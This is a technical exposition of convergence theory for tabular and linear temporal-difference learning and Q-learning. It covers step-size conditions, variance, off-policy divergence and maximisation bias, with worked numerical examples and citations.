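More walks don't remove this kind of difference. Dayan and Sejnowski call convergence of the mean "a very weak criterion" and illustrate it with a series of independent draws from the same distribution. The expected value of each draw is correct from the start, but the draws never settle. They also warn that mathematicians use "convergence in mean" for a stronger property, in which the average size of the error goes to zero. Theorem T only shows that positive and negative errors cancel when averaged over runs.

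With a single state and a table, the remaining fluctuation is easy to calculate. Suppose each run of the process consists of one payoff with variance σ². The learner replaces its estimate V̂ by (1 − α)V̂ + αz, so the variance v of the estimate becomes (1 − α)²v + α²σ². It stops changing when

v = ασ²/(2 − α).

If a fair coin decides whether the payoff is 0 or 1, the payoff's variance σ² is 0.25. With α = 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.115, however many payoffs the learner sees. Reducing α to 0.01 cuts the standard deviation to 0.035, but the learner then needs 69 payoffs instead of 7 to halve an initial error.

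The fluctuations can even grow without bound while the expected estimate converges. This happens at place 3 in the random walk with TD(1) and a step size of 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.67. The number of visits to place 3 varies from walk to walk, with a mean of 3 and a mean square of 15. Each walk multiplies the expected error by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the expected error shrinks quickly toward zero. But each walk also multiplies the mean squared error by 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 15 = 1.75, and the noise in the payoff adds to it. For TD(1) at place 3, the variance stays bounded only if the step size is below 0.4.

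Singh and Dayan (1998), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*, derived exact formulas for the expected error and variance of estimates that are stored in a table and updated after each run. On a random walk with 19 places, the formulas' predictions matched the average of more than three million simulated runs to four decimal places. They also found that the variance could diverge even as the expected error went to zero, for instance with λ = 0.8 and a step size of 0.105.

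One of their smaller experiments shows how misleading an average over runs can be. They used a walk with five places, payoffs of 1 and −1, and a variant of TD(λ) that treats repeat visits differently. The average squared error after 198 walks was about 0.3 over millions of simulated runs, but at around 6.5 million runs it jumped to 2.4 within 10,000 runs. In another batch, the largest squared error was above 200,000, although no correct value in this problem is larger than 1.

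These formulas also help explain why TD(1) did badly in Sutton's experiments. For a given step size on the 19-place walk, the expected error fell fastest with λ = 1, but a larger λ also left more error at the end. When Singh and Dayan chose the step size so that the final error was the same for every λ, an intermediate λ reduced the expected error fastest.

### TD(0) as Q-learning without choices

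Dayan's second result is that the fluctuations disappear for tabular TD(0) if the step sizes shrink. The proof is short because it uses a theorem about Q-learning, a method Watkins introduced in 1989.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward R and arriving in s′, it corrects Q̂(s, a) towards

R + γ max Q̂(s′, b),

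where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. If every state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise over and the target becomes R + γV̂(s′). This is exactly the TD(0) target, so anything proved about Q-learning also holds for tabular TD(0).

The theorem appeared in full in Watkins and Dayan (1992), *Q-Learning*. It applies to finite, discounted processes with bounded rewards. The mean reward may depend only on the state and the action, which makes the rewards conditionally unbiased. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one. Unlike in Theorem T, the learner can update after each step, and the process does not have to end. Watkins and Dayan also sketch an extension to undiscounted processes that are certain to end, which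 covers TD(0) on the random walk.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step that the learner has seen gets its own card, which lists the state, the reward, the next state and the step size. The cards are in a stack with the newest on top, and a card with the initial estimates is at the bottom.

To play from state A, you go down the stack, discarding cards until you find one that starts in A. You then toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the step size on that card. On heads, you collect the reward and continue from the next state on the card, using only the cards below it. On tails, you discard the card and look for another one that starts in A. If you reach the bottom, you collect the initial estimate for your current state and stop. Later rewards are discounted as usual.

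The expected total in this game is exactly the learner's current estimate for A. The three updates in the two-state example, with a step size of 0.1, can serve as a check. The top card records a move from A to A with a reward of 1. With probability 0.1 the player uses it, collects 1 and continues from A with the two older cards, which are worth 0.1 from there. With probability 0.9 the player throws it away and continues from A with the same two cards. The total is

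0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.199,

which is the estimate for A after the third update.

As the stack grows, the game's mean rewards and transition probabilities become averages over more and more cards. Because the recorded rewards and moves are unbiased samples, these averages converge with probability one to the true values for the real process. Reaching the bottom within any fixed number of moves also becomes less and less likely, so the initial estimates stop mattering. The value of the game therefore approaches the value of the real process, and so do the learner's estimates.

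The assumption of bounded rewards, which Tsitsiklis also points out, rules out some kinds of noisy feedback. For example, it excludes a sensor with bell-shaped noise, because such noise has no upper limit. Theorem T covers this sensor but has a weaker conclusion. Jaakkola and colleagues objected instead that the card game is specific to Q-learning and hides its connection to stochastic approximation. Their proof uses that connection and requires only that the rewards have finite variance.

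Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify by computer that Q-learning converges with probability one, and that TD learning does too when its estimates are linear in the weights. These proofs use the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, a general result about random sequences that decrease on average, instead of the card game.

### Probability one for TD(λ)

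The card-game argument does not cover λ above 0, because each card holds a single reward and a single move, while TD(λ) also uses rewards from later steps to correct a state's estimate. Watkins and Dayan say their theorem does not extend easily to this case, and suggest trying the methods in a 1978 book by Kushner and Clark.

Dayan and Sejnowski did so in their 1994 paper. With shrinking step sizes, the estimates increasingly follow the path that they would take without noise. For a table, this path obeys the differential equation

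dx/dt = −D(I − M)x,

where x is again the list of errors. The matrix is the one from Theorem T, and Dayan had already shown that its eigenvalues have positive real parts, so every solution goes to zero. In a single run, the real estimates then do the same with probability one, provided they stay bounded and the noise has bounded variance.

To keep the estimates bounded, Dayan and Sejnowski changed the algorithm slightly. They chose a large number B, then reset any estimate above B to B and any estimate below −B to −B. The correct values have to lie inside these limits, which is easy to ensure in the random walk because they are all between 0 and 1. They thought that much weaker conditions would probably be enough. The proof by Jaakkola and colleagues, also for TD(λ), has no such limits.

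The paper also gives a rate of convergence. If the step size after n walks is c/(n + 1), the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, but only if c times the real part of each eigenvalue of the matrix is above 1/2. On the random walk, c must be above about 2.03 for TD(0) and above 0.5 for TD(1). The natural-looking choice c = 1 is too small for TD(0). The slowest part of its expected error then shrinks only like n^(−0.25), so cutting it to a tenth takes more than 10,000 times as many walks, instead of the 100 times as many needed at the 1/√n rate.

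## Why does unbiased noise die out, and how fast?

The simplest case has one state and no future. On the nth visit the learner receives a report R, with mean r and variance σ², and updates its estimate by

V̂ ← V̂ + αₙ(R − V̂).

With αₙ = 1/n, the first report replaces the initial guess, and after n visits the estimate is the average of all n reports. Its variance is σ²/n, so the noise dies out as n grows.

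### Two conditions on the step sizes

Other step sizes work too. If x is the current error, one update turns it into (1 − αₙ)x + αₙ(R − r). Because R − r has mean zero given the past, the expected squared error after the update is

(1 − αₙ)²x² + αₙ²σ².

For small αₙ, each update removes a fraction of about 2αₙ of the old squared error and adds αₙ²σ² of new noise. The removals must never run out, or part of the initial error will remain, and the added noise should have a finite total. These are the Robbins–Monro conditions:

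Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

The step sizes n^(−η) satisfy both conditions when 1/2 < η ≤ 1, which includes 1/n. Rawat notes that Robbins and Monro proved only that the mean squared error goes to zero. Convergence with probability one was proved later.

If the step sizes have a finite sum, the learner's estimate may never reach the correct value. With αₙ = 1/(n + 1)², the updates multiply the initial error by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors is 1/2, so half of the initial error remains forever, even if the sensor is perfect.

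If the squares of the step sizes have an infinite sum, noise can keep disturbing the estimate. A constant step size leaves a permanent fluctuation, as Dayan's setting already showed, and step sizes that shrink too slowly can also fail. One example is αₙ = 1/√n with a sensor that is exact except that the nth report is wrong by √n with probability 1/n, equally often upwards and downwards. Its error has mean zero and variance 1 on every visit. But each wrong report moves the estimate by about 1, and since the probabilities 1/n add up to infinity, independent errors keep occurring forever. They become rare, with about 2.3 expected between the millionth and the ten-millionth visit, and the estimate recovers after each one. The mean squared error therefore goes to zero, but the estimate never converges in any single run. With αₙ = 1/n, the same wrong report would move the estimate by only 1/√n.

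The variance of the reports must also be limited. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a sensor whose nth report is n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Each report has an expected value of 1, and the step sizes n^(−3/4) satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. But every nonzero report raises the estimate to at least n^(1/4), so the estimate's peaks keep growing over a run.

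### From one state to a whole table

With several states, each estimate moves towards a target that depends on the other estimates. Tsitsiklis dealt with this in a similar way to Jaakkola and colleagues, at about the same time. *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (2020), which cites Tsitsiklis for the proof, describes tabular TD(0) as an asynchronous Robbins–Monro scheme, in which each step changes only the estimate for the current state.

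The proof starts from the errors x(s) = V̂(s) − V(s). Subtracting V(s) from both sides of the TD(0) rule and applying the Bellman equation gives, on a visit to s,

x(s) ← (1 − α)x(s) + α[ γ Σ P(s, s′)x(s′) + w ].

Here w is the noise from the reward report and the random next state. Conditional unbiasedness enters the proof in a single line:

E[ w | history ] = 0.

The rest of the argument needs only this line and a bound on the variance of w.

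Jaakkola and colleagues now split the error into two parts, x = y + z. The noise part z starts at zero and collects the noise, while y starts at the initial error and collects everything else:

z(s) ← (1 − α)z(s) + αw,

y(s) ← (1 − α)y(s) + αγ Σ P(s, s′)x(s′).

For each state, z is just the one-state problem with a true value of zero. It goes to zero with probability one if the step sizes used in that state satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. This is where the proof needs every state to keep coming up for ever:

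Σ α over all visits to s = ∞, for every state s.

If each state has its own visit counter and the step size is 1/n on the nth visit, infinitely many visits are enough. They may not be enough if the step size depends on the total number of steps t. For example, a state visited only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has infinitely many visits, but its step sizes 1/t add up to only 2. This has probability zero in a finite Markov chain where every state can reach every other, because each state is visited on a fixed positive share of steps in the long run.

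The remaining part, y, shrinks in rounds. Suppose γ = 0.9, the noise part now stays below 0.1, and no entry of y is larger than 5. The weighted average of the errors x(s′) is then at most 5.1, so every update moves y(s) towards a number no larger than 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.59. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, all entries of y eventually fall below 4.6. The next round brings them below about 4.23, and later rounds bring them towards 0.9. The bound on the total error, including the noise part, therefore approaches 1.

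In general, a noise part below ε leaves a total error of at most about ε/(1 − γ). Because the noise part goes to zero, we can repeat the rounds with ε = 0.01, then 0.001, and so on, so the total error also goes to zero. The order in which states are visited does not matter, because each round lasts until every state has had enough updates.

It remains to show that the estimates stay bounded, because the noise includes the random estimate of the next state and so has bounded variance only if the estimates are bounded. If no report exceeds C in size and the initial estimates lie within C/(1 − γ), the estimates always stay in that range. For unbounded reports, Jaakkola and colleagues consider a version of the process that scales all the errors down whenever they exceed a limit. They show that this version converges, so it scales the errors down only finitely many times, and the original process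 must then converge too.

Without discounting, an average of errors can be as large as the largest error, so the rounds would make no progress. For processes that are certain to end, Jaakkola and colleagues scale each state's error differently. In Sutton's random walk, for example, the errors at places 1 to 5 can be divided by 0.5, 0.866, 1, 0.866 and 0.5. If none of the scaled errors exceeds 1, none exceeds 0.866 after averaging over the next move, so the proof works with 0.866 in place of γ.

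The same theorem covers TD(λ), including the version that updates its estimates during a walk instead of at the end. Jaakkola and colleagues say no proof existed before for that version. As the step sizes shrink, the estimates change less within each walk, so the difference between the two versions vanishes. The conference version of the paper, *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, adds the condition that the step sizes within a walk become nearly equal.

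### What sets the speed

The value of a state is a weighted sum of mean rewards. In the two-state process,

V(A) = 5.5r(A) + 4.5r(B),

where the weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits and always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Consider a learner that knows the transition probabilities and only has to average the reward reports. If the report noise has variance σ² in both states, the variance of its estimate for A is

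5.5²σ²/N(A) + 4.5²σ²/N(B),

where N counts visits. With σ = 1 and 10,000 visits to each state, the standard deviation is 0.071.

Doubling the standard deviation of the reports quadruples the number of visits needed for the same accuracy. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the weights to 50.5 and 49.5, and the learner then needs about 100 times as many visits. Rare states also take longer to learn. A state that comes up once in 1,000 steps supplies about 20 reports in 20,000 steps, so with σ = 1 its mean reward is still uncertain by about 0.22, and its value by at least as much. This uncertainty has less effect on the values of other states if they seldom lead to the rare one.

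A TD learner also has to cope with random transitions. Chi and colleagues give a current bound for the case where randomness comes only from the transitions. It assumes known rewards between 0 and 1, γ of at least 1/2, initial estimates between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and a simulator that supplies an independent next state for every state in every round. With suitable step sizes, all S estimates are within ε of the true values, with high probability, after about

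S / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, for any ε up to 1. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 samples per state. At γ = 0.99 it gives 100 million. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factors.

The horizon is cubed here, but squared in the example with reward noise, because a random move can change the target by much more than one reward. The values of two states can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ).

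Real learners rarely have such a simulator. They see one long run in which successive states depend on each other, and the mixing time measures how long the starting state noticeably affects where the chain is likely to be. In Rawat's example, a chain with two states switches with probability 0.3 at each step. The probability of being in its starting state is 0.7 after one step and 0.58 after two, and the distance from the long-run value of 0.5 is multiplied by 0.4 each time. If the chain switched with probability 0.01, the multiplier would be 0.98. A run of 20,000 steps would then contain only about 200 switches, so the learner would have thousands of reward reports from each state but little evidence about the moves between them.

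In *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove that slow mixing changes the constants in their bounds but not the power of n at which the error shrinks. One constant grows like 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the mixing factor, so it is 30 times larger for μ = 0.98 than for μ = 0.4.

### How fast a single run converges

Liu and colleagues give convergence rates that hold with probability one along a single run of dependent states. With step sizes proportional to n^(−η), where n counts all steps and η is between 1/2 and 1, the squared error shrinks faster than n^(−ζ) for every ζ below 2η − 1. The best earlier result for such a general class of algorithms, from Qian and colleagues in 2024, required η above 2/3 and gave slower rates.

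| η | Exponent for the mean squared error | Exponent with probability one, 2026 | Exponent with probability one, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | up to 0.2 | no result |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | up to 0.4 | up to 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | up to 0.8 | up to 0.35 |

The theorem allows bounded noise in the rewards. The proof splits dependent noise into a martingale difference and a remainder that cancels over time, much like the split for the rater with persistent moods. Earlier proofs averaged over many runs at this step, but Liu and colleagues build the correction into their measure of the error, so the argument holds for each run. They say their rates are not the best possible. In 2002, Tadić had already reached the classical limit, a squared error of order (log log n)/n, for TD learning with step sizes proportional to 1/n, but under more specialised assumptions.

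The choice η = 1 gives the best rate in the table only if α is large enough, because with step sizes α/(n + 1) the exponent must also stay below 2(1 − κ)α. Here κ is the factor by which an average update shrinks the largest error when α = 1. In the two-state process, κ is 0.95 because each state receives half of the updates and γ = 0.9. With α = 1, the squared error therefore shrinks only like n^(−0.1), and halving the error takes about a million times as many steps. Exponents close to 1 require α to be at least 10.

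### Why 1/n is slow when γ is near 1

Giving each state its own visit counter helps only a little. If both estimates in the two-state process are 5 too low, the target for each is 4.5 too low on average, so the average TD error is only 0.5. With step size 1/n, each update removes a fraction 0.1/n of the common error, and about n^(−0.1) of it remains after n visits to each state. Halving it takes 1,024 times as many visits. At γ = 0.99 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many, which is more than 10³⁰. An error in the difference between A and B disappears much faster, because the next state does not depend on the current one, so the targets for both states have the same average error.

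Rawat's simulation of a machine that is either good or worn shows how much the step size matters in practice. The policy replaces the machine when it is worn, the discount factor is 0.9, and the true values of the two states are 5.34 and 4.31. For each of four step sizes, Rawat ran tabular TD(0) for 20,000 steps with 20 random seeds and measured the larger of the two states' errors at the end. In the step sizes, n is the number of visits to the current state.

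The predictions in the last column depend only on the sum of the step sizes. Each state receives roughly half of that sum, H, so a common error should shrink by a factor of about e^(−0.1H). If the estimates start at 0, the common error starts at about 5.

| Step size | Sum of step sizes | Sum of squares | Final error | Common error predicted from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.171 | 0.00 |
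| 1/n | 19.5 | 3.29 | 1.713 | 1.9 |
| 1/n^0.7 | 98.8 | 6.08 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 1/n² | 3.3 | 2.16 | 4.029 | 4.2 |

The prediction is close in every row except the one for the constant step size, where the remaining error is noise that never dies out. The constant step size breaks the condition on the squares but still beats 1/n by a factor of ten. Rawat concludes that step sizes proven to give convergence can still be far too slow for practical use.

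There are two simple remedies. One is to use step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as n^(−0.7), so that their sum grows much faster. The other is to keep the 1/n shape but make the steps larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ). One of the schedules behind the bound from Chi and colleagues does this, with step sizes 1/(1 + c(1 − γ)t), where c depends on the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

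A learner can also use more than one step size. In the simulations of *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), standard TD(0) did significantly worse than a variant with two step sizes. Those simulations used independent samples instead of following a single run.

### What λ trades

A larger λ makes the target rely less on the current estimates, but it also makes the target noisier, because each additional reward and move adds noise.

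For the two-state process, both effects have simple formulas. If all current estimates are too low by the same amount, the average TD(λ) target is too low by a fraction γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) of that amount. Once the estimates are correct, the target differs from the true value by

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

These TD errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the target is 1/(1 − γ²λ²) times the variance of a single TD error. With γ = 0.9:

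| λ | Share of a common error left in the target | Variance of the target, relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.26 |

A large λ therefore helps early in learning but mostly adds noise later. At γ = 0.99, reward noise gives the λ = 1 target about 50 times the variance of the λ = 0 target, so long targets are especially noisy when the horizon is long.

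A larger λ also makes up for badly chosen step sizes. With λ = 0.9 and step size 1/n, the common error shrinks like n^(−0.53) instead of n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 4 times as many visits rather than 1,024 times as many.

Jaakkola and colleagues describe λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. By "bias" they mean the error in a target that comes from the current estimates, which disappears as the estimates improve. A sensor that is wrong on average causes a different kind of bias, which changing λ does not remove, because even with λ = 1 the target is a sum of observed rewards.

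### When the variance is infinite

The proof for a whole table assumed that the noise has finite variance. Cayci and Eryilmaz compared plain TD learning with their clipped version on a circular random walk whose rewards had a tail index of 1.2, so the probability of a reward above x falls roughly like x^(−1.2). Such rewards have a finite mean but infinite variance.

Suppose a reward is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−1.2) for every x ≥ 1. Its mean is 6. Among a million such rewards, there is about a 6% chance that at least one exceeds a million, which alone would raise the average by more than 1. The typical error of the average shrinks like n^(−1/6), so cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many rewards.

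A cap changes the mean and the standard deviation of these rewards as follows:

| Cap | Mean of the capped reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 63 |
| None | 6 | infinite |

A fixed cap of 100 would leave a permanent error of 2 in the mean reward and a much larger one in the values. If the cap instead grows like n^(0.83), the error from capping and the remaining noise both shrink like n^(−1/6). The typical error falls no faster than with plain averaging, but the cap prevents a single enormous reward from ruining a run.

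Cayci and Eryilmaz prove guarantees for their own method, which clips the whole update instead of the reward. They bound the expected error and, with high probability, the error of a single run. Their rewards can be extreme, but the mean is still the quantity to learn. Robust averaging against corrupted reports uses similar tools but needs further assumptions about the corruption.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

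Convergence proofs of this kind are long and easy to get wrong. As Zhang points out, the first version of a standard textbook on stochastic approximation had a major gap, and the erratum to a 2012 paper on a related algorithm suggests that one of its main results was entirely wrong. Vajjha and colleagues in 2022 and Chevallier in 2024 had already used the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, respectively, to formalise Dvoretzky's theorem, the stochastic approximation result that Jaakkola and colleagues build on. Neither formalised the convergence of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

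Zhang's Lean proof for TD(0) includes the tabular case. It covers a single run of a finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other and the visits do not follow a fixed cycle. The step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν, where t counts all steps and ν lies between 2/3 and 1. The lower limit comes from the proof technique. The Lean proof also does not cover step sizes proportional to 1/t, although a proof on paper does. If the learner draws independent samples instead of following a run, the Lean proof allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

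People compute the average of a future update given the history by multiplying by the transition probabilities, usually without justifying the step. Justifying it in Lean took more work than any other step, about 1,000 lines or roughly a tenth of the project, because Lean defines conditional averages abstractly over infinitely long runs.

Zhang's theorem for TD learning does not cover noisy rewards because it treats the reward as a fixed function of the state, so the only noise comes from the transitions. The more general theorem behind it explicitly assumes that the noise averages zero given the history, as does the proof by Jaakkola and colleagues. It also limits the size of the noise. Bounded, conditionally unbiased reward noise should therefore fit this framework, but noise with a bell-shaped distribution would need a weaker assumption about its size.

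## Does the guarantee survive shared parameters and free choice of actions?

Lookup tables become impractical when a process has more states than a learner could ever visit, so most programs calculate their estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters. Most also choose their own actions instead of following a fixed policy. Either change can make the estimates wrong or make them grow without limit, even if every reward report is accurate.

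### Two states, one weight

A linear estimate, as in Dayan's proof, is a weighted sum of a state's features, the numbers in its vector. After each step, TD(0) changes each weight by the product of the step size, the TD error and the matching feature of the state just left.

Suppose the learner in the two-state process has a single weight θ, and the feature is 1 in A and 2 in B. Its estimates are then θ and 2θ, and no weight can produce both true values, 5.5 and 4.5. The least-squares weight, which minimises the average squared error over all visits, is θ = 2.9.

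TD(0) settles somewhere else. From either state, the discounted estimate of the next state averages 0.9 × 1.5θ = 1.35θ, so the average TD errors are

1 + 1.35θ − θ = 1 + 0.35θ in A, and 0 + 1.35θ − 2θ = −0.65θ in B.

A TD error in B moves the weight twice as far as one in A, because the feature there is 2. The process visits both states equally often, so the weight stops moving on average when

(1 + 0.35θ) + 2 × (−0.65θ) = 0.

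This gives θ = 1.05 and estimates of 1.05 and 2.11, both less than half the true values.

Dayan's 1992 paper already contained this result in general form. With linearly dependent state vectors, TD(λ) still converges in the mean, but for λ below 1 it generally does not reach the least-squares solution. TD(1) does, because its target is the full outcome, which does not depend on the learner's own estimates. With a smaller λ, the learner fits its weights to targets that include those estimates, which are wrong because the features cannot represent the true values exactly.

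### How far off is the limit?

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD(λ) also converges with probability one along a single endless run, and identified the limit. The run must keep visiting every state in a fixed long-run proportion, the step sizes must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the features must be linearly independent (no feature is a weighted sum of the others).

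Independent features are a much weaker requirement than independent state vectors. Wang and Zhang (2024) point out in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* that independent state vectors essentially amount to a table. The learner with one weight and two states meets the 1997 condition of independent features but not the older condition of independent state vectors.

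At the limit of TD(0), replacing each estimate by its average target and then finding the closest estimates the weights can produce gives back the same estimates. Closeness is measured with each state weighted in proportion to its visits. In the example, the two estimates average 1.58, so the targets are 1 + 0.9 × 1.58 = 2.42 for A and 1.42 for B. The closest pair of the form θ and 2θ is again 1.05 and 2.11.

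For TD(λ), the conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives the bound

error at the limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × least-squares error,

where "error" means the root mean squared error over visits. If the weights can produce the true values, the least-squares error is zero and the learner finds them for any λ. In the example they cannot:

| λ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Error | Bound on the error |
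|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 3.57 | 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 3.38 | 2.81 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.58 | 5.16 | 2.12 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.80 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The bound is very loose for small λ, but the error, like the bound, falls as λ rises. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy think the bound strongly suggests that a larger λ generally gives more accurate estimates, although in many experiments learning was faster with λ below 1.

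All four rows wrongly rank B above A. The features cause this error, because any positive weight makes the estimate for B twice the estimate for A. Unbiased noise in the reward reports would not change any number in the table.

*Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* notes that the 1997 theorem gave no explicit rate of convergence. Nearly all later work kept the theorem's condition on the features, which is often impossible to check, for instance when a neural network produces the features. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the estimates, so infinitely many settings of the weights are equally good.

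Wang and Zhang removed the condition for TD(0) without changing the algorithm. They showed that all possible limits give the same estimates, and that the learner's estimates converge to them with probability one. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) then added convergence rates for the mean squared error, including for λ above 0.

Wang and Zhang leave open whether the weights converge to a single point. When the number of states is finite, their theorem implies that they do. Every update adds a multiple of some state's feature vector to the weights, so the part of the weights that affects no estimate never changes. The estimates determine the rest, so if the estimates converge, the weights do too.

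### Divergence with rewards of zero

A wrong limit is at least a limit. For an example without one, take a process that moves from state 1 to state 2 and always gives a reward of 0. The features are again 1 and 2, so the estimates are θ and 2θ, and θ = 0 is exactly right. Suppose that the learner only ever updates state 1. Its TD error is 2γθ − θ, and each update gives

θ ← θ + α(2γ − 1)θ = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]θ.

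If γ is above 1/2, the factor in brackets is above 1 for any positive step size. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 it is 1.08, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 2,000 within 100 updates. The weight still grows without limit under step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, because their sum is infinite. Each update raises the estimate for state 1, but it also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises state 1's target by even more.

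Updates in state 2 would stop the weight from growing. Suppose the process always returns from state 2 to state 1. The TD error in state 2 is then 0.9θ − 2θ = −1.1θ. The feature value of 2 doubles the size of the update, so each update there multiplies θ by 1 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.78. One update in each state multiplies θ by 1.08 × 0.78 = 0.84, so the weight shrinks to 0 as the updates repeat.

The proportion of updates in each state therefore causes the divergence. With small step sizes, the weight grows only if more than about 73% of the updates are in state 1. No policy could produce that proportion, because every visit to state 1 leads to a visit to state 2, so state 1 gets at most half of all visits.

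The same reasoning works for any number of states and features. With zero rewards, the average update to the weights shrinks them if

average of v(s)² − γ × average of v(s)v(s′) > 0,

where v(s) is the current estimate for the state that the learner updates and v(s′) the estimate for the next one. The product v(s)v(s′) is never more than half of v(s)² + v(s′)². If the learner updates states as often as the policy visits them, s and s′ have the same long-run distribution, so the averages of v(s)² and v(s′)² are equal. The left-hand side is then at least (1 − γ) times the average of v(s)², which is positive unless all the estimates are already zero. But when the learner updates only state 1, v(s′)² is always four times v(s)², and the argument fails.

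Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that, for any set of long-run proportions and any different set of sampling proportions, some process with those long-run proportions and some choice of features will make TD(0) diverge under that sampling.

A table does not have this problem, because correcting the estimate for state 1 does not change the estimate for state 2. TD(1) also avoids it. Its target does not contain the learner's estimates, so sampling states in other proportions only changes how much each state counts in the least-squares answer.

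Such proportions arise naturally in off-policy learning, where the learner evaluates one policy using data from another. For example, a hospital might evaluate a new treatment rule using records of patients treated under the old one. The learner can multiply each update by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken. This corrects the average update at each state, but it does not correct how often each state appears in the records.

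Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* that gradient-TD methods restore convergence by adding an auxiliary variable. In the example with γ = 0.9, the average TD error in state 1 is 0.8θ, and ordinary TD(0) adds 0.8αθ to the weight. A gradient-TD method instead moves an auxiliary variable y towards 0.8θ and subtracts 0.8αy from the weight. Once y reaches 0.8θ, the weight changes by −0.64αθ, so it shrinks. The method multiplies by 0.8 twice, so the weight would also shrink if that factor were negative.

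The convergence proof for the new method in that paper requires the averaged equations for the weights to have exactly one solution, so it does not cover Baird's counterexample, a well-known 1995 example of divergence. In the two-state example, the condition fails only at γ = 1/2, where the average TD error is zero for every weight.

With nonlinear estimates, such as those of a neural network, updating states in proportion to how often the process visits them does not guarantee that TD(0) converges. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a smooth nonlinear function for which it diverges under such updates. They called the example somewhat contrived and could not say whether neural networks would fail in the same way.

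### The maximum of noisy estimates

Choosing actions causes a different problem, even when the values are stored in a table. The Q-learning target uses the largest estimate among the available actions, which is too high on average while the estimates are noisy. Tabular Q-learning still converges to the correct values when the reward noise is unbiased, as Watkins and Dayan, Tsitsiklis, and Jaakkola and colleagues proved.

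Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the learner has one report for each, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of the two reports is −1 only if both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5,

although each report is unbiased and no action is worth more than 0. With ten actions, the expected maximum is 0.998. TD(0) with a fixed policy avoids this because it averages over next states instead of picking the highest estimate, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased.

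More data reduces the excess. With 100 reports per action, the expected maximum for two actions falls to about 0.056, and it approaches zero as the noise in the estimates does. With a constant step size, that noise never vanishes, so the excess is permanent.

Bootstrapping also multiplies the overestimate that comes from taking the maximum. Suppose all rewards average 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the largest estimate in each state exceeds the average estimate by 0.1. If the average estimate is m, the targets average 0.9(m + 0.1). The average settles where m = 0.9(m + 0.1), which gives m = 0.9, nine times the original excess.

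In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Hado van Hasselt showed how large the effect can become. In a simulated game of roulette, the learner could choose among 170 one-dollar bets, each losing about 5 cents on average, or leave the table. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning with step sizes of 1/n valued every bet at more than 22 dollars. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, the estimates were still between 9 and 10 dollars. The payouts were random but not misleading, and the theorem guaranteed that the estimates would eventually be right.

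The remedy in that paper keeps two separate tables, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂, and a coin flip decides which one to update at each step. To update the first table, the learner uses it to choose the best next action, a*, but takes that action's value from the second:

target = R + γQ̂₂(s′, a*), where a* maximises Q̂₁(s′, a).

In the example with two worthless actions, a lucky report in the first table may determine which action is chosen, but it gives no information about the error in the second table. The second table's estimate for the chosen action therefore has an expected value of 0, which is correct.

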